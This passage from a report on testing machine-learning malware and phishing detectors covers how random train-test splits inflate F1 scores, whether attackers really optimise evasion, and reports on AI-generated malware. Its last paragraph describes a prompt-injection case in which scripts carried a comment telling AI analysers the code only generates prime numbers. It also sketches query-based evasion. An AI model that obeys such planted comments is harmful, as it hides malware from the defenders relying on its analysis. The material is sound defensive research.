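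| Study | Detector | F1 with random division | F1 when training came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Linear support vector machine (DREBIN) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Random forest (MaMaDroid) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Linear support vector machine (DREBIN) | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The researchers didn't alter any of the test apps to beat these detectors. Ordinary changes in software and malware lowered the scores, and an adaptive attacker would presumably lower them further.

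An unrealistically high share of malware in the test set can hide the problem completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the random forest on a set of apps that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps, its F1 score was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. Both scores are consistent with a detector that catches about 97% of malware but flags about half of all harmless apps. To avoid these distortions, testers should train only on files older than the test files, take the malicious and harmless test files from the same period, and mix them in realistic proportions.

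### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used a model's gradient to compute an input that would evade it. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 about which a security company's neural detector was uncertain. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

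This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't optimise. A page disguised well enough to get a confident benign score would not have been among the uncertain pages. It may also be impossible to tell from a finished page how its author designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they can't yet prove it.

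*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that optimised attacks are especially unlikely against network intrusion detectors, particularly those that keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see the model's gradients, that the systems aren't designed to answer their queries, and that traffic features depend on one another. It argues that simple changes are the more practical threat because they require no knowledge of the detector. An attacker who can query the detector doesn't need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how such an attacker could make random changes and keep the best, much as EvadeML does.

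Laboratory results show what an attacker could achieve with a given amount of knowledge and effort, but not how many attackers will try. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because those attackers are more common. *The Attacker Moves Second* likewise describes detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though its own attacks defeated all of them.

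A buyer needs to know how many common tricks the detector catches and how many hours an expert needs to evade it. The number of tricks caught matters most to a company that mainly receives mass-produced scams. If a company's payments are large enough to attract a scammer willing to spend a week on the attack, the time an expert needs matters more.

Published research is of limited help with the second figure. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. They found that 78 considered only deep learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

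### Whether AI tools make adaptation cheaper

The time it takes to write each variant matters to an attacker who needs 100 of them for a 63% chance of success. Writing them by hand at one an hour would take 100 hours, but a language model writing one a minute could produce them in less than two.

Attackers are already using AI to write new code. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an AI-generated script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion in June. The attacker had used it to map the victim's network. Signatures of known malware could not catch a one-off script, but the rest of the intrusion used ordinary methods, starting with a stolen password.

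IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes another script, probably AI-generated, that kept attackers connected to a server for more than a week. IBM calls such malware "relatively unspectacular" but says that AI lets attackers develop it in a fraction of the time. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) reports that an IBM analyst expects later versions to be better at evasion. An analyst at Huntress says that AI can write effective scripts but that complex malware still takes attackers a lot of work.

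Larger collections of samples provide mixed evidence. Arctic Wolf, a security company, reports that signature-based antivirus products failed to detect 39% of its AI-assisted samples when it collected them. It could link only 1.4% of the malware to known targeted attacks or attackers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found that only 12 of 405 samples had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company.

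Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reads the Unit 42 figures as a sign that AI hasn't made malware more successful. The figure of 12 out of 405 suggests that few of these programs had reached real victims. But it doesn't show how often attackers succeeded when they tried, because most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests or submissions from researchers.

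AI-generated variants may also be less independent than the formula assumes. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says advertising fraud campaigns have grown from tens of apps to hundreds. But the apps look mass-produced or share technical features, so a detector that recognises a shared feature could catch many of them.

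The evidence in these reports is stronger for AI making new code easier to produce than for attackers using AI to study a particular detector. Attackers have adapted to AI-based analysis, but with a very simple trick. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a malicious script with a comment telling AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers and doesn't need analysing. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts. In Fetterman's tests, the most effective comments of this kind swayed the analysis in about 35% of runs. A non-generative detector wouldn't follow the comment, and a rule that searched for its exact words would catch all ten scripts, at least until someone reworded the comment.
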